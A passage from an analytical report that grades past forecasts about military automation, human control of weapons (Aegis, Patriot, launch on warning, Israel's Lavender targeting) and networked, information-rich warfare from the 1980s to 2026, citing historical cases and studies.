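Later writers still argue that speed will take people out of the decision, but they give few dates. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes "hyperwar", in which human decisions might almost vanish from the cycle. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, discusses an American project to plan operations with AI agents at "machine speed" and objects that war also depends on politics and judgement. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*,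 answers such forecasts by noting that analysts were already predicting in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less. The US Navy's Phantom fighters went to Vietnam with missiles and no gun because planners expected no more dogfights. Dogfights happened anyway, and the Navy set up its Top Gun school to teach pilots how to win them.

### Missile defence

The argument is strongest for a ship defending itself against missiles. A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A missile travelling at 280 metres a second then arrives in 100 seconds, and one travelling at 800 metres a second arrives in 35. In that time the crew must identify it, choose a weapon and fire early enough for the interceptor to meet it some distance from the ship. Nobody can do this by hand if several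 missiles come at once.

Navies and armies therefore automated the job. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Aegis, which dates from the 1980s, has four modes:

| Mode | What people do | What the system does |
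|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Judge with the system when and at what to shoot | Tracks, advises and carries out |
| Automatic special | Set priorities, such as bombers before fighters | Decides how to meet them |
| Automatic | Watch, and can override | Works without them |
| Casualty | Nothing necessarily | Does what it calculates will save the ship |

People now make the decision earlier, when they choose the system's mode. That is reasonable if conditions stay as they expected. According to Singer's *Robots at War* (2009), a land version of Phalanx that American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan found incoming rockets and mortar rounds by radar and shot down about 70 per cent of them. Its targets were easy to recognise, and none had a person inside.

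On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Singer blames the crew's faith in the ship's Aegis combat system, which he says displayed the Airbus as an F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation came close to the opposite view, finding that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy had an interest in defending its radar, but the recorded data support its finding on this point. Aegis was in its least automatic mode, so the case is better evidence of people failing under time pressure than of machines failing.

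The Patriot shootings of 2003 point the other way. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile attacking its radar, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that in the second case a headquarters had the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired although nobody had ordered a launch. The Defense Science Board later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and called for more human control.

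The forecasts have had mixed results for defence against intercontinental missiles, the case DARPA and Latham had in mind. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that aim at warheads coasting through space. Coasting takes about 20 minutes, so soldiers still have time to decide whether to fire, though computers do the tracking and aiming. Golden Dome, the shield President Trump announced in 2025, revives the idea of weapons in orbit that hit missiles in their first minutes of flight. If engineers get that part to work, Latham's two to three minutes will apply again, and a duty officer will have little time to do anything except leave the system switched on.

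### Launching nuclear weapons

The same logic seemed to have much worse consequences for nuclear weapons. American land-based missiles sit in silos that an attack could destroy, so a president who waits for the explosions may lose them. Launch on warning means firing them while the attacking missiles are still in the air. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), an article in the magazine *Science for the People*, described it as a scheme that would leave the decision entirely to machines, with at most a yes or no from the president.

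A president would have little time to decide whether to launch missiles in response to a Soviet attack. National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report that estimated US missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A Soviet missile from Siberia took about 30 minutes to arrive. If officers needed five minutes to detect and confirm an attack, the president would have at most 18 minutes, less the time for a briefing and for passing on the order. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might take 12 minutes, which would leave almost no time to decide.

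False alarms were the strongest objection to launching on warning. In November 1979 a misplaced training tape set off the warning system, and staff took six minutes to discover the mistake. By then ten fighters had orders to take off and missile crews were on low-level alert. Clifford Johnson, an American, sued the defence secretary, arguing that the launch-on-warning capability was unconstitutional. A court dismissed the suit in 1984, and the Ninth Circuit heard his appeal in 1985 (*Johnson vs. Weinberger*).

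Randall Forsberg, who ran a disarmament institute, made the best forecast in Schaefer's article. She said that nobody would ever implement a totally automated system, but that the Pentagon would build faster procedures that allowed a launch under attack. Both predictions have held. The declassified records show that American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan gained options for launching on warning or under attack and left the decision to the president.

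The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system the West calls Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) explains how it works. The high command switches the system on in a crisis. If the system then loses contact with the leadership and its sensors detect nuclear explosions, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can send up rockets that fly over the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no officers, but the leadership rejected it.

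Perimeter was partly a way to avoid haste. A leader who is sure that the country's forces will retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Submarines give American leaders the same assurance. Schaefer pointed out that bombers and submarines, two-thirds of the American nuclear force, would survive a perfect strike on the silos. So the third step of the speed argument fails here, because the side that fires first does not escape destruction, and a mistaken launch starts the war that the weapons are meant to prevent.

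In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the United States and China, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no way to verify compliance. It also sets no limit on how much of the warning and advice may come from software, and a president with ten minutes to decide depends on both.

### Choosing targets in Gaza

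In its war in Gaza, Israel has used automation in a decision with much less time pressure. Its army uses software called the Gospel to propose buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the software had produced 100 targets in a day during the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 in Gaza in a year.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a second program, Lavender, rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, one source said, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly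 to check that the person was a man.

The Israeli army disputed this. It told *The Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and not a list of targets, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither side has published records that would show an outsider how long each review took. Six officers agreed on the main points, which is serious evidence, but they were describing the first weeks of a long war, and practice may have varied between units.

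If the reported figures are right, the reviews had little need to be so fast. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take one person about 206 hours. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or just over nine weeks for 100 officers working 40-hour weeks, which an army at war could manage. The hurry came from the pace at which commanders wanted to strike, because a man asleep at home does not force a decision within seconds the way a missile 35 seconds from a ship does.

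The sample doesn't justify the short reviews either. At one error in ten marks, 37,000 marks include about 3,700 errors. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch the women marked by mistake but miss every misidentified man.

### Approval without checking

Most forecasters wrote as if people would either make the decision or have no part in it. They seldom described a person formally approving whatever the machine proposed, too quickly to check it. Schaefer came close in 1981, when she called the president's power to veto an automated launch nearly useless because there would be so little time to use it. The supervisor Adams described is in a similar position. By 2009 Singer was arguing that human control in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases had shrunk to a veto that crews were unwilling to use.

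If software makes a proposal every two minutes and a careful check takes 30 minutes, a headquarters needs 15 people checking at any moment. With three, it can check a fifth of the proposals properly, give each one six minutes, or slow the software down. Staffs under pressure to strike will be tempted to give each proposal six minutes, and later even less, because most of their early approvals will have turned out fine or produced no complaint that reached them. Singer cites research in which operators who controlled two drones instead of one performed on average 50 per cent worse. At about the same time, the US Army was planning for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots.

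A hurried reviewer may still catch a gross mistake, such as a hospital listed as a target, and officers can do much of the checking earlier by testing the software and choosing which kinds of target it may propose. But a reviewer cannot form an independent opinion in 20 seconds, because that requires evidence beyond the machine's own summary and time to read it.

The arrangement suits armed forces because it keeps most of the speed and leaves a named person responsible. It is also hard for outsiders to detect, because a log showing that an officer approved every strike looks the same whether the officer studied each file or just pressed a button.

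### What the rules require

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding.

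The directive exempts from that review some weapons that defend ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. The Pentagon has thus accepted the speed argument where attacks do outpace people, and requires special permission elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to autonomous weapons generally, arguing that they infringe basic principles of human rights law. Like the directive, it defines them by whether sensors or people select the target, so neither definition covers software that only makes recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes certifying military AI before a contract is awarded, which would at least show officials where a system is reliable.

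In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, which the company refused to drop. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude for such weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, but that a supplier should not decide what a lawful military operation may include.

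The speed argument came up in the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *The Washington Post* reported that Pentagon officials had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had suggested they call the company to work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. Waiting for permission makes least sense when a missile is incoming, but the example does not help settle who should pick a stationary target. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label by two votes to one.

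### How the speed forecasts did

DARPA and Latham get a partial mark for 2026 because the large shield they discussed does not exist, though smaller defences rely on automation. Adams also gets a partial mark because people no longer direct each shot in close-in missile defence but still direct most drones. Forsberg said "never", which has no end date, so her grade covers only the years so far.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
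|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against nuclear missiles depends almost entirely on automation (DARPA, Latham) | None given | Military need | Cannot be graded | Partly right |
| War can be fully automated, with no direct human intervention (Barnaby) | 31 December 2016 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Wrong |
| People are far from the battle, and unmanned aircraft dominate it (Kurzweil) | 31 December 2009 | Extending a measured trend | Wrong | Partly right |
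| Most flying weapons are tiny, some the size of insects (Kurzweil) | 31 December 2019 | Extending a measured trend | Wrong | Partly right |
| Supercomputers reach 1,000 trillion operations a second (McClure) | 31 December 2004 | Extending a measured trend | Wrong | Right but late |
| A machine commander is feasible in the near future (McClure) | None given | Military need | Cannot be graded | Wrong |
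| Weapons become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct (Adams) | None given | Military need | Cannot be graded | Partly right |
| Autonomous, networked robots are the norm in battle (Joint Forces Command) | 31 December 2025 | Expert judgement | Partly right | Partly right |
| Nobody fully automates launch on warning, but faster procedures allow a launch under attack (Forsberg) | None given | Expert judgement | Cannot be graded | Right |

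## Forecasts of a networked battlefield with few secrets, 1984–2009

The forecasters who expected speed to leave commanders with little role assumed that commanders would have a poor picture of the fight. Others expected the picture to become so good that commanders would seldom have to guess. They relied on measurable trends: each year sensor range grew, computers got cheaper and radio links carried more data.

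Most of these forecasts claim that armed forces would collect far more information and share it widely, and that uncertainty, which soldiers call the fog of war, would largely vanish as a result. In the air raid on the carrier group, the claim about sharing comes true when every ship has the same dozen aircraft on its screens. For the claim about uncertainty to come true, the crews must also know which aircraft are decoys, what the pilots will do next and whether another dozen are coming from behind.

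The hope predated the 1980s. In October 1969, General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, told an Army audience that within ten years sensors and computers could let the Army find and target an enemy "almost instantaneously".

### A Soviet marshal's tenfold gain

In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, published an article for the anniversary of victory over Germany, most of it about American weapons. He wrote that new non-nuclear arms would raise the power of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude", according to the translation in *The Fab visualizations*, an online account of the period. He listed automated systems that search for targets and destroy them, accurate long-range missiles, remotely piloted aircraft and new electronic controls.

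For a single target, Ogarkov was justified in saying "at least" an order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten. A weapon's accuracy is measured by its circular error probable, the radius around the aiming point within which half the shots land. If that radius is *c*, and a bomb destroys anything within *r* metres, the chance of destroying the target is 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). If a bomb wrecks a tank within 10 metres, an unguided bomb with a *c* of 60 metres has a 2 per cent chance, and a crew would need about 120 of them to be 90 per cent sure. A guided bomb with a *c* of 6 metres has an 85 per cent chance, so two are enough.

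The calculation assumes that somebody knows where the tank is. If a sensor saw it moving at 30 kilometres an hour ten minutes ago, it could now be anywhere in an area of 79 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Precise weapons are of little use against moving targets without fresh information, so people who believed in the weapons soon began to forecast that this information would be available.

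Ogarkov was extrapolating from American projects such as Assault Breaker, a DARPA effort to find tank columns far behind the front and hit them with guided weapons. The Americans knew he was worried, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, later wrote that his office had thought it useful to make the Soviets worry more by investing further in such systems. Ogarkov gave no date for his predicted tenfold gain, but guided bombs achieved it against tanks, bridges and bunkers in the 1991 Gulf War.

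### Hiders and finders

Marshall then asked an Army lieutenant colonel on his staff, Andrew Krepinevich, whether the Soviet theorists were right. His answer circulated in July 1992, and a think tank published it ten years later as Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*. It predicted that "warfare will become more of a competition between 'hiders' and 'finders'." Anything an enemy could identify and track would run a high risk of destruction, anywhere in the country, not only near the front.

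Kott and Perconti found no time horizon in this assessment, but it does give a loose one. Krepinevich judged that the change was in its early stages and "could run another one or two decades", which puts the deadline at the end of 2012 on the latest reading. He based the timing on history rather than on any trend in sensors. He compared 1992 with the early 1920s, when armies had tanks, aircraft and radios but had not yet worked out how to combine them, and noted that combining them had taken a generation. The office does not seem to have held firmly to this timing. By August 1995, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution*, it was investigating a revolution "over the next twenty to fifty years".

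Krepinevich expected future enemies to evade American weapons by using decoys, digging tunnels, moving constantly, and staying so close to American troops that long-range weapons could not safely fire. The Gulf War had shown that American forces could not reliably find mobile Scud missile launchers, and they had needed nearly six months to connect their systems well enough to realise a fraction of their potential.

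He predicted more boldly that tanks, crewed aircraft, large warships and large satellites would all become less central. By 2012 this was mostly wrong, because American units in Iraq and Afghanistan had asked for more armour. In Ukraine, tanks now spend much of their time under cover, well back from the front, while drones do much of the killing. But crewed aircraft and carriers remain central to American forces.

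### Seeing everything

Four years later, the claim about information became official policy. In *Joint Vision 2010*, published in July 1996, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forecast that better sensors and networks would make the battlefield "considerably more transparent to those who achieve it". He acknowledged in the same passage that this would not eliminate the fog of war. The document's central term was "information superiority", which meant being able to collect, process and pass on information without interruption while exploiting or blocking the enemy's efforts to do the same.

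Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a Pentagon civilian, carried the idea into the organisation of units. In the Navy's professional journal in January 1998, they forecast that networks would allow "a much faster and more effective warfighting style". They called this network-centric warfare. Its most ambitious element was self-synchronisation, in which units that all see the same picture and know the commander's aim coordinate with one another without waiting for orders. AFCEA sets out the chain of claims that the Pentagon sent to Congress in 2001:

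1. Networks improve the sharing of information.
2. Sharing gives everybody a better and more uniform understanding of the situation.
3. Units with that understanding coordinate themselves and act faster.
4. Missions therefore succeed far more often.

The mathematical support came from Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its members. Ten units can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Gunderson (2009), in *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)*, mentions later studies that put the growth at *n* log *n*, so going from ten members to a hundred multiplies the value by 20 instead of 100. Neither formula accounts for the time it takes to read messages. If a captain receives one message an hour from each of a hundred units, spending 36 seconds on each takes the whole hour.

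Cebrowski and Garstka argued largely from business examples such as the retailer Wal-Mart. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel Hammes replied that they were predicting total dominance from business studies. Unlike a shop's suppliers, who want it to know what is on its shelves, an enemy wants the network to be wrong. In a 1999 book, Garstka and two colleagues wrote that the information age would "surely significantly reduce" the fog and friction of war, but they added "or at the very least change the nature of the uncertainties", which would be true whatever happened.

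Admiral William Owens made the strongest claim. In his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (October 1995), written while he was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he forecast a growing gap between the United States and any opponent in "awareness and understanding of everything of military significance". He thought the change could be complete "early in the next century" if the Pentagon hurried. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), Owens described a corps commander looking at a live, three-dimensional image of the whole battlefield and knowing "the precise location and activity of enemy units", even at night or under trees.

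A reader in 1995 would probably have taken "early in the next century" to mean by about 2010. Owens's condition was partly met. Donald Rumsfeld made this kind of "transformation" the Pentagon's main programme from 2001, but Owens was still complaining that year that the forces sent to Afghanistan might have been the wrong ones.

In the 1995 introduction he also conceded to his critics that nobody would ever understand a battlefield perfectly, but argued that the new systems would reduce the fog of war enough to give a "radically better edge", at least as long as the opponent did not have them too. He complained that people who expected enemies to find ways round the technology seldom explained how, though Krepinevich had done so three years earlier.

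### Historians and the demand for information

Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, had already given the main reason to doubt such forecasts in *Command in War* (1985). He treated the history of command as a race between the demand for information and the means of supplying it. When the supply improves, commanders attempt more complicated operations and want to know more before they begin, so the demand grows too. Extra information also takes time to read and compare.

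Vietnam was van Creveld's main modern example. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still, each asking for reports. Because the radios worked well, all three could interrupt the company commander. Van Creveld thought that a commander who lacks information can either process more of it or arrange the army so that it needs less, for instance by giving junior leaders a goal and letting them decide how to reach it. He concluded that the armies that reduced their need for information usually won.

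Like Van Creveld, Cebrowski and Garstka wanted junior leaders to decide for themselves. They thought a shared picture of the battlefield would make this possible, whereas Van Creveld valued independence because he expected the picture always to be bad.

Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, based his argument on how armies had fought since 1918. By then artillery and machine guns could destroy almost anything in the open, so competent armies learned to spread out, use cover and move in short rushes while other troops fired. Later weapons made exposure more dangerous but were not much more effective against soldiers who were already hidden. In 1996 Biddle applied this to the Gulf War, using simulations of a tank battle fought on 26 February 1991. In the simulations, American losses were much higher if the Iraqis posted proper outposts and dug their tanks in correctly. Biddle concluded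 that advanced technology was highly effective against unskilled soldiers, and that forecasters who credited technology alone for the victory would be surprised by skilled ones. In 1998 he extended the argument to theories of future war, including the claims about information.

Operation Anaconda, a battle in eastern Afghanistan in March 2002, gave Biddle a good test case. Before the attack, the Americans turned every available surveillance system on a mountainous area of about 10 by 10 kilometres, which is tiny compared with the area an army corps fights over. Biddle found that they had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before ground troops ran into the rest. Rocks and caves helped hide the defenders, who had prepared for attack from the air.

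In *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book, Schrage (2001) raised a different objection, that people with the same information can still disagree. Currency traders have nearly perfect access to the same data, yet every purchase needs somebody who thinks it wise to sell. Schrage also drew on a study by an Army officer, Scott Snook, of an incident in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. A radar plane with an excellent view of the airspace was supposed to be controlling both pairs of aircraft. Snook found no single cause. A pilot misidentified the helicopters, an identification device apparently failed, and the radar plane's crew had seldom trained as a team. More information would have helped only if somebody had combined it correctly in the few minutes available.

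In April 2003 H. R. McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel, finished *Crack in the Foundation*, a study at the Army War College with Biddle as his adviser. McMaster had led the tank company at the centre of the 1991 battle that Biddle analysed, and he later became President Trump's national security adviser. McMaster (2003) found that the Pentagon assumed commanders would be able to predict an enemy's next actions "with a very high degree of confidence". The joint concept he examined described future enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, but then treated them as a system of nodes and links that sensors would map, without explaining how those difficulties had been overcome. He praised real-time pictures and the tracking of friendly forces, but objected to designing an army that would be in danger whenever it knew less than expected.

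### Iraq in 2003

McMaster dated his study 7 April 2003. Four days earlier, at a bridge code-named Objective Peach, over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, American soldiers had fought the largest Iraqi counterattack of the war. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes the battle from the perspective of Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion held the bridge.

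| | What reached Marcone | What arrived at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi units | One brigade, from the airport | Three brigades, from three directions |
| Iraqi soldiers | No figure | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Iraqi armour | No figure | 25 to 30 tanks and 70 to 80 armoured carriers |
| Marcone's force | | 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles |

This was the kind of target that sensors find most easily. Marcone believed the Iraqis had done nothing special to conceal themselves. His men won because they had better tanks, better training and air support.

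The case was typical of the ground war. Walter Perry of the research organisation RAND, who worked on a largely classified study of the campaign, told MIT Technology Review that headquarters at division level and above had an adequate view of the battlefield, while front-line commanders in the Army and the Marines all complained that theirs was terrible. He called this a digital divide. The Marines wrote in their own review that their division found the enemy "by running into them". This evidence is testimony gathered soon after the war, but the two services fought on separate routes and gave the same account.

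The failure was mostly in the last link, from headquarters to the advancing columns. Commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the communications capacity of their predecessors in 1991, and at times they received so much information from aircraft that they had to stop accepting it. The Army relied on microwave relays to send pictures forward, but the relays worked only when stationary, and the columns were moving. One brigade's intelligence officer reported computer lock-ups of ten to twelve hours. In three cases, Iraqis attacked vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence.

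Blue Force Tracker, the satellite-linked map of friendly vehicles, kept working because it needed little bandwidth. A vehicle's identity and position fit into about 800 bits, so a link that carries 64,000 bits a second can send 80 such reports every second. A 50-megabyte aerial photograph would take an hour and three-quarters over the same link. Engineers later increased the available bandwidth. Friendly vehicles are also easier to track because they report their own positions, whereas someone has to find an enemy vehicle first.

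The forecasts held up much better in the air war. Cebrowski, by then the Pentagon's director of force transformation, pointed out that more than half of the aircraft took off without a target and received one in flight. During a sandstorm in late March, a radar plane found a Republican Guard unit on the move, and bombers hit it with satellite-guided bombs. Self-synchronisation worked in one case in Afghanistan in late 2001, when a pilot reported lights in the mountains, a special forces team identified a Taliban convoy, and a Navy plane bombed it within minutes, with no general involved. That account comes from John Arquilla, a prominent advocate of such warfare, and the Taliban had no aircraft.

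Opinions of the war depended on where people had been during it. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, wrote in a 2004 memoir quoted by DMZ Hawaii's *The Critical Networks Are Social* that the technology promised commanders an "Olympian perspective", which was roughly true at his headquarters. In April 2003, Loren Thompson, a Washington defence analyst, said in the Los Angeles Times article *The Eyes and Ears of War* that information "changes everything". Eighteen months later, with an insurgency under way, he told MIT Technology Review that a network only moved information around and lacked the sensitivity to keep up with unconventional enemies.

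Gunderson, of the Naval Postgraduate School, thought in 2009 that the principles of network-centric warfare had proved valid, and that the Pentagon had neglected them while al-Qaeda applied them using the ordinary internet. But he found that experience did not support the forecast of less uncertainty, because the flood of relevant and accurate data had itself become a source of uncertainty.

### Trading armour for information

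The Army had meanwhile planned its future around the forecast. Future Combat Systems was a family of crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors on a single network, which planners wanted complete by 2014. In 1999 the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, had set a goal of deploying a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, so the new vehicles had to be light enough to transport by air. They were to replace tanks weighing about 64 tonnes with vehicles weighing less than 20, whose crews would survive by knowing where the enemy was and shooting first.

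Stuart Johnson, who had co-edited the book that Owens introduced, described this to MIT Technology Review as substituting information for mass. If the network failed, he said, the Army would have small vehicles that were less capable and more vulnerable. If a heavy tank survives nine hits in ten and a light vehicle survives two in ten, the light vehicle is eight times as likely to be lost when hit. To keep its losses equal to the tank's, information would have to prevent seven of every eight hits that the tank would have taken. The network gave almost no warning at Objective Peach, and it could seldom warn of bombs buried in roads, which were killing many Americans in Iraq by 2004.

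The cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, and independent Pentagon estimates exceeded $200 billion. The software grew from 31 million lines of code to about 95 million by 2008, according to Congress's auditors, and only a handful of the 44 technologies that the programme depended on were mature. The vehicles' weight rose to about 27 tonnes as engineers put armour back.

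Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced the cancellation of the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon closed the programme that summer after spending roughly $18 billion. His main reason was that awareness was "expected to compensate for less armor", which he did not think reflected close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also had two wars to pay for, so the cancellation does not by itself show that the premise was wrong, but no army has since replaced its tanks with light vehicles that rely on knowing where the enemy is.

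Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argued that forecasters should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. That is easier to see in hindsight. Still, Krepinevich had warned in 1992 that enemies would force fighting at close range and that vehicles would need protection for it, so the Army had access to this argument from the start.

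### Ukraine and the visible battlefield

Owens had made his promise conditional on an American monopoly, which he thought might last years or even decades, and which lasted about two decades. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that China and Russia learned from 1991 and spent decades building sensors and long-range missiles, and that China now has the world's leading missile force. In February 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, warned that "communications will be disrupted", according to Janes.

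The war in Ukraine is the first large one in which both sides can watch the front continuously. Both fly drones day and night, and Ukraine uses its Delta system to share what its drones see. A vehicle driving in the open within about 15 kilometres of the front is likely to be attacked within minutes. In June 2023 Russian defenders watched Ukrainian armoured columns approach through minefields in the south and stopped them, inflicting heavy losses. Krepinevich's sentence about hiders and finders describes these conditions well.

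Both armies have nevertheless achieved surprise repeatedly, usually by giving the other side something to misread.

- Before the invasion of February 2022, commercial satellite pictures showed Russian forces around Ukraine, and the United States put them at up to 190,000 troops. Many governments still thought that President Putin was bluffing. France's head of military intelligence lost his job over it, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack.
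- In the summer of 2022 Ukraine talked openly about retaking Kherson in the south. Russia moved troops there, and in September Ukraine broke through thin lines near Kharkiv in the north-east, taking the city of Izium within five days.
- In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region. They had gathered near a border that Russia could watch, jammed Russian drones and told most of their soldiers only shortly beforehand. Russian commanders reportedly dismissed warnings.
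- In November 2025 Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk in thick fog, which grounded or blinded many Ukrainian drones.

The sensors failed at Pokrovsk, and better ones may fix that problem. In the other cases, the failure was in interpretation. A camera can count tanks, but it can't show where they will attack if the enemy commander hasn't decided yet, and a commander who has decided can position them to mislead. Vision software like Maven's speeds up the counting, but people still do most of the work of figuring out what the enemy intends.

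The war also supports Biddle, though not completely. Soldiers survive by moving in twos and threes, digging in and staying under trees or nets, as his account predicts. But drones have made movement so dangerous that even skilled units struggle to gather enough troops for an attack, which is a bigger change than he expected from later weapons. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US Naval War College's journal, describes the general pattern as a paradox, in which new technology reduces some of war's difficulties and amplifies others.

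### Separate grades for sharing and certainty

The claim about sharing was partly right for 2010, because American headquarters had such sharing by then but front-line units often did not. Maven and Delta have since made it right. The claim about uncertainty was wrong at its deadline and is still wrong, even for armies with far better sensors than Owens described. Van Creveld and Biddle gave no dates, so their forecasts could not be early or late. A single war in which commanders knew nearly everything would have refuted them, but no such war has happened.

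| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons become at least ten times more destructive (Ogarkov, 1984) | None given | Extending a measured trend | Cannot be graded | Right |
| Anything the enemy can track is at high risk, far behind the front too (Krepinevich, 1992) | 31 December 2012 | Organisations and history | Partly right | Right |
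| Tanks, crewed aircraft and large warships become less central (Krepinevich, 1992) | 31 December 2012 | Organisations and history | Wrong | Partly right |
| American forces collect and share far more information, so they see much more of the battlefield (*Joint Vision 2010*, 1996; Owens, 1995) | 31 December 2010 | Extending a measured trend | Partly right | Right |
| Uncertainty about the enemy largely vanishes (Owens, 1995 and 2000) | 31 December 2010 | Extending a measured trend | Wrong | Wrong |
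| Networked units act faster and coordinate themselves (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) | None given | Extending a measured trend | Cannot be graded | Partly right |
| The information age reduces the fog of war or changes its nature (Garstka and colleagues, 1999) | None given | Extending a measured trend | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| Light vehicles that rely on information replace heavy armour (US Army, Future Combat Systems) | 31 December 2014 | Military need | Wrong | Wrong |
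| More information creates more demand for it, and uncertainty remains (van Creveld, 1985) | None given | Organisations and history | Cannot be graded | Right |
| Skilled troops can still hide from advanced sensors and weapons (Biddle, 1998) | None given | Organisations and history | Cannot be graded | Right |

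## Studies that graded many military forecasts at once

The forecasts graded so far in this report are mostly ones that people remember, often because they were bold or badly wrong, so grading them one at a time cannot show how often military forecasts come true in general. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this by grading dozens or hundreds of forecasts under a single rule, and found success rates from 14 to 89 per cent. The highest rates come from the study that covers military command most directly.

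### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti drew their 81 statements from five sources of the 1990s. Thirty-three came from *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), a book by the Washington defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. Twenty came from a 1996 article in *U.S. News & World Report*, in which the journalist Newman collected other people's forecasts. Sixteen came from a report by Michael Vickers for a defence think tank, and 14 from an Army study of future war associated with General Robert Scales. The last 12 came from *The War in 2020* (1991), a novel that Ralph Peters wrote while serving as an Army intelligence officer. These counts add up to 95 rather than 81 because Kott and Perconti merged predictions that several sources had made.

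Each statement received between four and ten marks from the study's Army scientists. The 637 marks produced an average of 0.76 out of 1.

| Category | Statements | Average mark | A typical statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 14 | 0.95 | Cameras see in bad weather, day or night |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 | A drone works as a jammer |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 | Commanders stay linked to the common picture on the move |
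| Weapons fired at unseen targets | 12 | 0.75 | A mortar round is precision guided |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 | The uniform protects against chemical agents |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 19 | 0.66 | A vehicle runs on a hydrogen fuel cell |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 9 | 0.50 | A gunship carries an electromagnetic gun |

Kott and Perconti put the average score at 0.87 for the three information categories and 0.65 for the four physical ones. They calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. But their test treats each statement as separate evidence, and many of them describe the same few developments. Palm-sized drones, helmet cameras and a network of drones over the battlefield all needed small cameras and good radio links, so they tended to succeed together. The gap is probably real, but less certain than the test suggests.

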